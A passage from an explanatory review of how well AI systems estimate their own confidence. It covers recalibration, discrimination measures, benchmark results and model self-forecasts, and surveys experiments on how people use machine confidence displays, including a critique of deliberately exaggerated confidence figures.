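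Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the held-out cases by raw confidence and fits a step function that never decreases as raw confidence rises. If answers with raw confidence in the 60s are right 50% of the time and an equal number in the 70s are right only 40% of the time, it merges the two bands and assigns both a confidence of 45%. It can correct a distortion of almost any shape, but with few labels it will also fit random noise in the sample.

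These corrections do little to improve discrimination. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a correction that keeps their order leaves it unchanged. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling can still change AUROC slightly, although neither adds any information about the case. Isotonic regression creates ties when it merges bands, and temperature scaling can reorder cases when there are more than two possible answers. For example, at a temperature of 2, an answer with 77% confidence against five rivals at 4.6% each drops to 45%, while an answer with 51% against a single rival at 49% stays at about 50%.

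Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to every image. It is right on 95% of daytime images and 50% of night-time ones, and two thirds of the images are from daytime. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so recalibration will change every 90% to 80%. Like System A, the classifier is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing cases. To pick out the night images, an engineer would have to add another input to the recalibration, such as the time of day.

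The Brier score, on which System A did slightly better than System B, combines the two qualities. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a standard way to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p),

where p is the overall share of right answers and calibration error here uses squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels depart from the overall rate. System A gets 0 − 0 + 0.21. System B gets 0.24 − 0.21 + 0.21. Recalibration could remove System B's 0.24 and bring its score down to zero, but could do nothing for System A.

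Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an extreme real case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had GPT-5.2-Codex review finished software patches by another copy of itself. Its average estimated chance of success was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.58. A correction can achieve an error that low by moving nearly every estimate close to 35%, much as System A gives 70% for every case.

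A confidence score needs better evidence to discriminate better between right and wrong answers. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a calibrator on the whole record of an agent's run, not just its final output, and reports consistent gains in both calibration and discrimination.

### Single questions

The best-known public record of calibration on hard questions is Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions on which each model gives an answer and a percentage. When it appeared in early 2025, models got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. In late 2026 the top model gets 54.8% right with an error of 39. (These errors are root-mean-square figures, which give large gaps extra weight.)

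Much of that improvement could have come from accuracy alone. If a model reported 94% confidence in every answer, its error would fall from 84 to 39 as its accuracy rose from 10% to 55%, with no improvement in its self-assessment. The second-placed model is more impressive because it gets 46.5% right with an error of 20, which means its average confidence cannot be above about 67%. Another model with almost the same accuracy has an error of 51.

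Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the apparent overconfidence, since a model that confidently gives a right answer scores badly if the key is wrong. According to a wiki article on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The Center for AI Safety has since released a continually corrected version.

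A tester can let models decline to answer instead of asking them for a confidence percentage. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* does this with factual questions and measures how many of the questions a model fails to get right are ones it answered wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate, with 79% right, but its net score is 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description implies, Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Fable is the better choice for getting the most correct answers, but Gemini's refusals are a much better guide to which questions should go to a person.

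Calibration figures like these are easier to find than AUROC. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROC for several OpenAI models on 135 medical trials. GPT-5 scored 0.92, GPT-4.1-nano 0.87, GPT-4.1-mini 0.79 and GPT-5-nano 0.64, so the ranking did not follow general ability. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the forced-choice questions, so it has no AUROC for them. This will happen more often as models improve, so testers have to keep finding harder cases, and a rate measured on hard cases may not carry over to everyday ones.

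A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked to express it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number. Small models are especially poor at stating their confidence as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

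Agreement among a model's repeated answers does not reliably show that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three confidence signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Fifty questions are too few to rank the signals, but none was strong enough to use alone.

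### Forecasts before the work begins

A supervisor would rather know the chance of success before assigning a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models could predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, though most could tell solvable from unsolvable tasks better than chance, as measured by AUROC. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where overconfidence fell and AUROC rose.

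Language models also overestimate their chances of success on longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. On a set of 100 tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

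GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was better than the small models' scores of 0.30 to 0.40. However, GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks on average, and someone who knew this in advance and forecast 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or better. At least before recalibration, GLM-5.2's forecasts for individual tasks were therefore slightly worse than giving every task the same forecast.

Kaddour and colleagues had one copy of a model attempt 100 difficult software repairs. Another copy estimated the chance of success before and after each repair, and could read the code but not run it. In a further condition, the researchers told the estimator to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate. The table gives AUROC first and calibration error second.

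| Model | Actual success | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.64 / 0.24 |

All three models separated success from failure slightly better before seeing a patch than after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. With 100 tasks, the differences are too small to be sure of. The 95% interval for Claude's forecasts runs from 0.49 to 0.78. But the overconfidence is clear, with Gemini's forecasts before the work averaging 99%.

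Searching for bugs improved every model's calibration. GPT's estimates fell by about as much for good patches as for bad ones, which recalibration could have achieved for less money. Claude's fell by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, which suggests that its search found real faults, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The models in these studies are no longer the newest. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) covers 33 models that take images as well as text, including some from the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 generations. Before each model answered any test questions, Kim and Moon asked it to predict its accuracy on each of several kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or judging depth. This is close to asking a machine where its competency boundary lies.

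Open models predicted 84% accuracy on average and reached 72%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash underestimated their accuracy, by 18 and 12 points. A model can also predict its overall accuracy well but misjudge which tasks it will do worst on. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and got 87%, yet it predicted its lowest accuracy for searching high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks.

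Kim and Moon then compared the kinds of task in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' forecasts identified which kind was harder for them in 52% of cases, barely better than chance. The average accuracy of other models identified it in 94%. A team that wants to know where a model is weak would learn far more from how similar models perform than from asking the model.

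Most of that 94% reflects tasks that are hard for every model. Kim and Moon tested whether a model's forecasts also reflected its own particular weaknesses. For each kind of task, they calculated how much better or worse the model did than other models' results would suggest, did the same for its forecasts, and correlated the two. The correlation averaged 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero. They then had the model answer five unlabelled questions of each kind and averaged its output probabilities, which gave a correlation of 0.26. This is still modest, but it shows that some information about a model's particular weaknesses becomes available once it starts work.

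Both sorts of weakness matter for a team that includes a person, because people may find a task easy even when every model fails at it. However, Kim and Moon compared models only with other models.

Experience seems to improve a model's general caution more than its knowledge of particular weaknesses. Kim and Moon gave models a record of their past answers, marked right or wrong, and the models' forecasts of their own success mostly repeated the overall success rate in the record. Kim and Moon also trained models to predict their own accuracy. On new kinds of task, the trained models predicted their overall accuracy about right but picked the harder of two kinds in only 48% to 68% of cases.

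Barkan and colleagues found something similar when they offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer contracts, and its profits rose, although the AUROC of its confidence estimates did not. From the start, those estimates had contained some useful information about which tasks to refuse, but the model profited from it only when it became more selective.

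### Long tasks

On a task that takes hours, a warning of failure halfway through would save much of the wasted time. To test whether such a warning is possible, Li and colleagues had five models search the web for answers to difficult questions, using up to 80 tool calls, and state their confidence at each step. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and the measures based on token probabilities all had AUROCs of 0.60 or less, and at 90% of the way they were all still below 0.70.

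This seems to happen because the agents keep changing direction. One agent, for example, had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried one search after another, then jumped to 85% when it found the right man. The early figures were for searches it later abandoned. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than intervening midway.

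They also computed semantic entropy and other agreement measures from eight complete runs of each task. Despite the extra computation, these measures mostly did worse than the percentage the model stated at the end of a single run.

The final AUROC is high compared with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews of finished patches. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. A web search often ends either with a page that confirms the answer or without one, and the agent can report which. A software patch can look right and still fail a test that the reviewer was not allowed to run.

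The changes in confidence seen during programming tasks are also not something a supervisor could safely treat as a warning. Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model watch the work, and the second copy's confidence usually fell as the work went on, by nearly the same amount whether the repair later succeeded or failed. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model about its own confidence, and Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed.

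Some apparent self-knowledge may only reflect how long an agent is taking. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the uncertainty in agents' token probabilities on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. This uncertainty predicted success with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81, but a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the text scored 0.77, 0.85 and 0.86. Agents that are in trouble tend to take longer, and a supervisor can detect that by timing them.

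### Where confident errors come from

All these methods rely on signs of uncertainty in a model's answers, so they have the most trouble with errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned the wrong date for a bridge may give that date ten times out of ten, with high probability each time. Agreement will then be perfect and semantic entropy will be zero.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy might help with this, because the training includes its confident mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) tried this on ten models, using multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a probe together with small adjustments to the model, then tested it on topics absent from the training questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 when models without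 this training stated their confidence as a percentage.

However, the trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but further away it mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Consistency misses these errors, but it is a more general signal, which may also be why the 2024 semantic entropy probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on accuracy.

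Even a plain classifier can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must divide 100% between them even for a photograph of a chair. If the photograph produces logits of 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the classifier will report "cat" with 99% confidence. The same can happen with more realistic inputs, such as a scan from a new machine. Kim and Moon found a related weakness when models forecast their own accuracy on difficult images. On counting tasks, 22 of 27 open models predicted almost the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three, though every open model did worse than its forecast as the number grew. For blurred images, most made the opposite mistake and expected their accuracy to fall too far, often to zero.

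Training makes language models more likely to make confident errors. Yax and colleagues, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), point to training and tests that reward a model for always answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns nothing. A blind guess among four options then earns 0.25 points on average, so even guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess loses 0.5 points on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

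Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, normally with scoring that rewards right answers but doesn't penalize wrong guesses. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this scoring harms calibration, and adds a reward for accurate confidence to the one for right answers. A penalty such as the Brier score can provide this incentive, because it is lowest on average when a model with a 60% chance of being right states 60% confidence. The new reward substantially improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions absent from training.

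Later work is less encouraging. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue mathematically that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict, because the change to the model that most improves accuracy can worsen calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore trains the answer and the confidence separately. They report that it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had the best calibration of the methods they compared. But when *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested DCPO, most of its confidence values were close to the maximum and its calibration error was 29%. An extra training stage before reinforcement learning made the values more spread out and lowered the error.

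Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that earlier training methods that reward calibration still leave models overconfident on inputs unlike the training data, and also reduce reasoning ability somewhat. Their method uses the model's confidence in its reasoning to adjust its confidence in the answer, and improves calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. But a model can also reason confidently from a false premise, so anyone who plans to use such a signal to decide which cases to hand over should first test it on the kind of cases the system will handle.

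## How people respond when a machine shows its confidence

A machine's confidence estimate is useful only if people act on it, and McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a stall. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

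The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The other pilots knew roughly how often the aid was wrong but not when, like someone using System A from the invented ten-case example, which gives every answer the same confidence.

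People need to know when to doubt an aid because bad advice can be worse than none. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an icing experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's status, and nine had a display of commands. Both displays helped when accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who used them did worse than those with no aid, and commands hurt performance more than status information did.

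### One figure for the machine or one for each case

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several levels of information in one experiment. The 272 online participants used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. Some had help from a classifier that was right in 80% of the cases.

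| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The group that saw case-by-case confidence got about 33 of the 40 cases right, while the AI alone got 32 and unaided people got 31. This is complementarity, but the group beat the AI by only about one case. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers recruited the unaided group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

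Behzad and colleagues chose the cases in their experiment so that the AI had suitably low confidence in four of its eight errors and misleadingly high confidence in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's predictions, those who also saw its confidence followed it less often on the first four errors and more often on the other four. Showing confidence therefore helped with some errors and did harm with others, and its net benefit depended on the mix the researchers had chosen. It could have made users worse off if the AI had been confident in most of its errors.

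Telling people a machine's overall accuracy doesn't ensure that they rely on it, even when it is much more accurate than they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered 37.0% of the questions in a difficult task correctly on their own. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% when they were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time and then saw its answers. If the AI's record held for these questions, they would have done far better by accepting every answer. Explanations of the AI's answers made participants more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

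In another experiment, reported in *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI assistant's confidence scores discriminate better between its right and wrong answers. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. The assistant gave each person an answer with a confidence score, and the researchers varied both its accuracy and its discrimination. People made better decisions with an assistant that discriminated better. In some cases, a less accurate assistant with better discrimination helped them more than a more accurate one.

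Li and Steyvers also describe ideal users, who follow the machine only when it is more likely than they are to be right in that case. This requires users to judge themselves as well as the machine, and the machine's confidence can interfere with that. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged incomes alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and the shift could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on which answers were right reduced the effect. Without such feedback, a highly confident machine may make people surer of their own judgment when they should be comparing it with the machine's.

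### A robot that reports before it sets out

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* is the most direct test of machine self-confidence as a guide to who should drive. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed paired 155 people online with a simulated robot that had to cross a grid about 30 squares wide. The map showed only the ground near the robot and the places it had already been. The grid had craters, which ended the run, and debris, which could knock the robot into a neighbouring square when it was driving itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control or abort the run.

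Each participant did some runs with a confidence report above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", and some runs without one. For some participants these reports were informed, meaning that the robot had simulated the run 100 times and turned the results into an outcome assessment. For others, the computer picked one of the five possible phrases at random. Separately, the researchers gave some people a robot that drove well and others one that made a random move about half the time. Nobody told the participants which kind of robot or report they had.

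The bonus scheme gave people a reason to choose carefully. They started each run with 5 points and lost all 5 for hitting a crater, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. Steering the robot across the whole map by hand used about 3 points, the same as aborting. Someone who was sure they could steer around the craters would score higher on average by leaving the robot to drive all the way only if its chance of success was above 40%.

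Runs with informed reports ended in a crater significantly less often than runs with none. The researchers give the effect size as a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association between reports and outcomes) to 1 (perfect association). This seems too high, since their chi-squared value of 19.8 from 904 runs gives about 0.15. The test also treats the runs as independent, although each person contributed several, so the result is somewhat less certain than the published p-value suggests.

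People also aborted more runs when they saw a report. The researchers suggest that the report gave participants an idea of how hard the task was. Aborting made sense when the robot would otherwise have fallen into a crater, because it saved 2 points. But participants who aborted a run that they or the robot could have finished gained nothing from the warning. Fewer failures therefore do not necessarily mean that more robots reached the goal.

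The researchers measured who did more of the driving by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing the result by the total number of moves. If the robot made 24 moves and the participant made 6, the score is 0.6. Scores range from −1, when the participant made every move, to 1, when the robot did. As intended, people took over more of the driving when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good".

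People tended to follow the machine's confidence reports whether or not they were accurate, so a bad report could misdirect them. Those who saw "very bad confidence" tended to take the controls even if the computer had picked the phrase at random. With only about eight runs each, participants had little chance to discover that the reports could be wrong, and no one had given them a reason to doubt them. The study left random reports out of its tests of outcomes and trust, so it does not show how many extra failures the false reports caused.

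The informed reports may also have been flawed. According to the description of the method, the robot simulated its good driving policy on every map, apparently even when it would then make random moves half the time. If so, the reports for the bad drivers were accurate about how hard the map was but overstated how well the robot would drive.

Self-reported trust depended far more on how the robot drove than on what it reported. People rated robots that drove well about one standard deviation higher on both reliability and capability. Informed reports raised both ratings slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that participants did not count honest reporting as part of the robot's performance.

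The same team reported another online study at a robotics conference that year, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), in which a robot reported its proficiency relative to its operator's expectations. The reports improved performance and helped operators choose a suitable level of autonomy, and this time trust rose too. According to Israelsen and colleagues, this study also compared informed reports with random ones. That comparison makes it less likely that people did better simply because they saw a message on the screen.

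Israelsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the doughnut truck, in which 255 online supervisors saw maps of delivery runs and approved or cancelled each one. Supervisors earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if they approved a run that ended in capture, and lost a little for cancelling. Those who saw both the outcome assessment and the solver quality score did significantly better than those who saw one or neither, and trusted the truck slightly more. Supervisors could not drive the truck themselves, so the experiment shows that confidence reports help people decide whether a job should go ahead, which is an easier question than who should do it.

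### Cars that display their doubts

A confidence report given before departure goes out of date, so experiments in driving simulators have used displays that update during the drive. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a display that continuously showed how well the car could handle the conditions. On average, these drivers took over faster when they needed to than drivers without the display, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

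Beller and colleagues (2013) tested a symbol that showed drivers when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a larger safety margin, measured as time to collision. They were also more aware that the automation could fail. Unlike the drivers in the snow, they trusted the car more than drivers without the symbol did.

In two experiments, a display of the car's confidence made driving safer, but drivers' trust in the car fell in the first and rose in the second. A designer who judged the displays by trust would have rejected the first and kept the second. Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) looked at whether a person's trust rises and falls with a robot's performance while the two share control. In a related experiment, Desai and colleagues (2013) found that feedback about a robot's confidence affected when people took control, independently of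 how much they trusted it. Reliance is therefore a better measure than trust, especially when researchers can compare it with whether the person or the machine would have done better.

A display that gives good warning lets people use their attention elsewhere, as the drivers who looked away from the snowy road did. But if the display shows high confidence when the car has misjudged a patch of ice, a driver who has learned to wait for a warning will not get one.

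### What readers infer from fluent prose

Chatbots usually don't show their confidence as a percentage or symbol, but people still judge how sure a chatbot seems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from output probabilities.

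People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so the explanations had not conveyed all the information in the models. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, readers estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

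A chatbot's default style already suggests high confidence, so a chatbot without a confidence display is not a neutral starting point. Changing the wording is easy, but the wording can be no more informative than the model's internal confidence.

### Numbers, phrases, colours and warnings

Numbers are the most exact way to show confidence, and the only way that lets users compare it directly with a known success rate of their own. In the grid-world study, a participant who knew that the robot was worth using above a 40% chance of success could have applied that rule to a percentage, but the label "bad confidence" did not show whether the robot's chance was above or below 40%. However, people often reason poorly with probabilities, and Behzad and colleagues cite research in which other ways of showing uncertainty improved trust calibration.

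Phrases are easier to read but may convey fewer levels of confidence than the designer intended. The grid-world robot used five phrases. Across all the runs with reports, people drove significantly more after "very bad" or "bad" than after "fair", "good" or "very good", but no significant differences were reported within either set. People seem to have treated the five phrases as roughly two levels, which may be enough when the only choice is whether to take the controls.

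In a 2009 experiment reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether the image contained an enemy target. A detection aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present as 75% with a long red bar, 50% with a medium orange bar or 25% with a short yellow bar. These figures were perfectly calibrated, because the researchers put targets in exactly 75%, 50% and 25% of the corresponding images.

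With clear images, students reported a target in 34% of cases when the aid was 25% confident, 52% when it was 50% confident and 77% when it was 75% confident. They also raised more false alarms as confidence rose, reporting a target in 26% of empty images when the aid was 25% confident and 63% when it was 75% confident. Spain and Bliss describe this as a drawback of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's cue replace one's own thinking.

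Some of the increase was reasonable. If three quarters of the images contain a target, a person who saw only a blur should lean towards reporting one, and will then be wrong about more of the few empty images. But although the students roughly followed the calibrated confidence figure, they did not make the best decisions with it. Based on the published averages, they got about 17 of the 24 clear images right at 75% confidence. They would have got 18 right by reporting a target every time.

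Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores (the "expert") and others that it was obsolete (the "novice"), although it performed the same for both groups. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, students reported a target in about 20 of 24 cases with the "expert" and 18 with the "novice". People can therefore respond differently to the same percentage depending on what they have heard about the machine. Because the number, the bar's length and its colour always changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

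Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested some features of a confidence display separately. Twenty-five people used a joystick to guide a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot's confidence concerned the person's goal, not its own chance of success, so the experiment is more relevant to how to display confidence than to whether to hand over a task. One visual display put a box around the most likely object. A more detailed one put boxes around all the candidates, with percentages and colours from red to green. One spoken version named the most likely object, and the other gave a longer message, such as 60% for a bottle and 40% for a cup.

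All four displays made the robot's guess match the person's goal more of the time and reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four did not differ significantly on either measure. Showing the percentages therefore brought no measurable gain in coordination over showing only the best guess, though a study of 25 people could easily miss a small one.

Participants' preferences depended on the task. For placing groceries on shelves, 52% liked the rich visual display best and 24% the simple one. For sorting recycling on a cluttered table, 16% liked the rich display best and 48% the simple one. Few people chose the long spoken messages in either task, and one participant said they were so distracting that it was impossible to concentrate. Unlike a number, which people can glance at when it is useful, speech arrives when the machine produces it and takes time to hear.

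A display can show how a machine's confidence has changed as well as its current level. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) says the display in the 2006 icing experiment showed both. Confidence of 60% may call for preparation if it was 90% a minute ago, but for patience if it was 30%. McGuirl and Sarter did not compare this display with one that showed only current confidence, so it is unclear whether the trend itself helped. In Taylor's own work on simulated air combat, the autonomous system revised its assessments several times a second, and the designers had to slow the display down to a pace that a pilot could follow.

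Another option is to show a cue only when a person's misjudgment of the machine would lead them to the wrong choice. Taylor describes a method by Okamura and Yamada (2020) that compares the machine's chance of success, the person's chance of success by hand, and the person's belief about the machine's chance. Suppose the machine succeeds 60% of the time and the person 70%, but the person thinks the machine succeeds 80% of the time. The person will leave the work to the machine when they should do it themselves, so a cue appears. If they thought the machine succeeded 65% of the time, they would still overestimate it but would rightly do the work themselves, so no cue would appear. Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of cue, and each improved trust calibration compared with no cue.

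A warning that takes the person's own chances of success into account comes closer than any ordinary confidence display to identifying the cases where the machine would fail and the person would succeed. But it needs two more estimates, and the person's belief has to be inferred from behaviour such as repeatedly leaving the machine in charge. When an intermittent warning is silent, the person also can't tell whether the machine is confident and right, confident and wrong, or the warning system has stopped working.

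### The case for exaggerated confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that if people do not respond in the best way to an AI's actual confidence, a designer could display a different figure. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people revise their judgments after seeing an AI's advice, then worked out which displayed confidence would lead to the best final judgments. This often meant making the AI look more confident than it was, even if its original confidence was well calibrated. In experiments with hundreds of people, on tasks with images, text and tables of data, people's final answers were more accurate with the altered figures.

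Overstating a machine's confidence can improve results when the user is too hesitant to follow it, as an invented example shows. A calibrated machine handles 100 cases, with 80% confidence in 60 of them and 55% in the other 40. The user is right 60% of the time in both sets but follows the machine only when it shows at least 90%. With the true figures, the user never follows it and gets 60 cases right. If the designer displays 80% as 95% and 55% as 60%, the user follows the machine in the first set and gets 48 of those right, plus 24 of the remaining 40, for a total of 72. A user who followed the machine whenever it was more likely to be right would also get 72 with the true figures.

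Like most recalibration, the alteration doesn't change which cases the machine is more confident about, so it can't help a machine whose confidence is poor at separating its correct answers from its errors. In the experiment with a 76% accurate AI, users reached only 49.8% accuracy, which suggests that reluctance to follow a better adviser can lower accuracy enough to be worth correcting.

Exaggerated figures harm people who take them at face value. Suppose a specialist is right 85% of the time in both sets of cases and follows the machine whenever its displayed confidence is higher than that. With accurate figures, the specialist decides every case and gets 85 of 100 right. With exaggerated figures, the specialist follows the machine on the 60 cases marked 95%, and the total falls to 82. The same distortion that helped the hesitant user therefore worsens the specialist's results. A designer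 could fit a separate distortion to each user, but would need to know how accurate each user is and how each responds, and would have to revise the figures as users improve.

The altered display also misleads people about where the machine's competency boundary lies. A manager might let the machine act alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. None of the 100 cases meets that standard, but the altered display shows 60 of them as meeting it. The machine gets 12 of those 60 wrong, when the manager had agreed to accept at most six errors.

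The other experiments give further reasons for caution about exaggerating confidence. Behzad and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice more often when it came with high confidence, and exaggeration raises the stated confidence of wrong advice as well as right. The grid-world participants acted on reports that the computer had picked at random. People who act so readily on false reports depend on the designer having chosen the distortion well and on conditions not changing afterwards. A short experiment also can't show how people behave once they discover that a reported 95% means 80%, which was the worry about inflated reports at the 2015 symposium.

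Exaggerating the machine's confidence is easiest to defend when the only goal is a better answer now, users are known to rely too little on the machine, and nobody will use the figure for anything else. A supervisor deciding how far to trust a robot needs an accurate figure. A designer who wants to overcome users' hesitation could report the percentage accurately and add a separate recommendation, such as "80% confident; people who accept this advice usually do better". However, inaccurate commands did harm in the icing experiment, which is a reason to test such advice before pilots or anyone else relies on it.

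## How users learn where a machine is strong and where it is weak

A confidence signal can prompt a person to make a decision about the current case, as when a supervisor sees "very bad confidence" and takes the controls. It might also teach the person something lasting about the machine. A supervisor who has seen that report at several wet doorways may work out that the robot drives badly on wet floors, and from then on take over on any wet floor, whatever the robot reports.

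Lasting knowledge of a machine's strengths and weaknesses helps users when its confidence signal can't, such as when the machine is confidently wrong, the display has failed, or someone has to plan tomorrow's work before the machine has seen any of it.

To show that users learn about a machine's weak areas from its confidence figures, researchers would have to test them without the figures. Two groups could work with the same machine and get the same feedback, but only one would see the machine's confidence. Both would then decide whether to rely on the machine in new cases, with no confidence shown. If the group that had seen the figures chose better, its members would have learned something from them about where the machine is weak. Confidence figures could help people notice what the hard cases have in common, but that group might not choose better, because people could also watch the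 figures and never look for a pattern.

No published experiment seems to have run this test. The studies of icing displays, census judgments and grid-world robots measured people's decisions while the signal was on the screen. *As Confidence Aligns* included a final stage without the AI, but it measured how sure people were of their own answers, not whether they knew where the AI was weak. Most of what researchers know about this kind of learning comes from experiments in which people learned from the machine's successes and failures.

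### The error boundary

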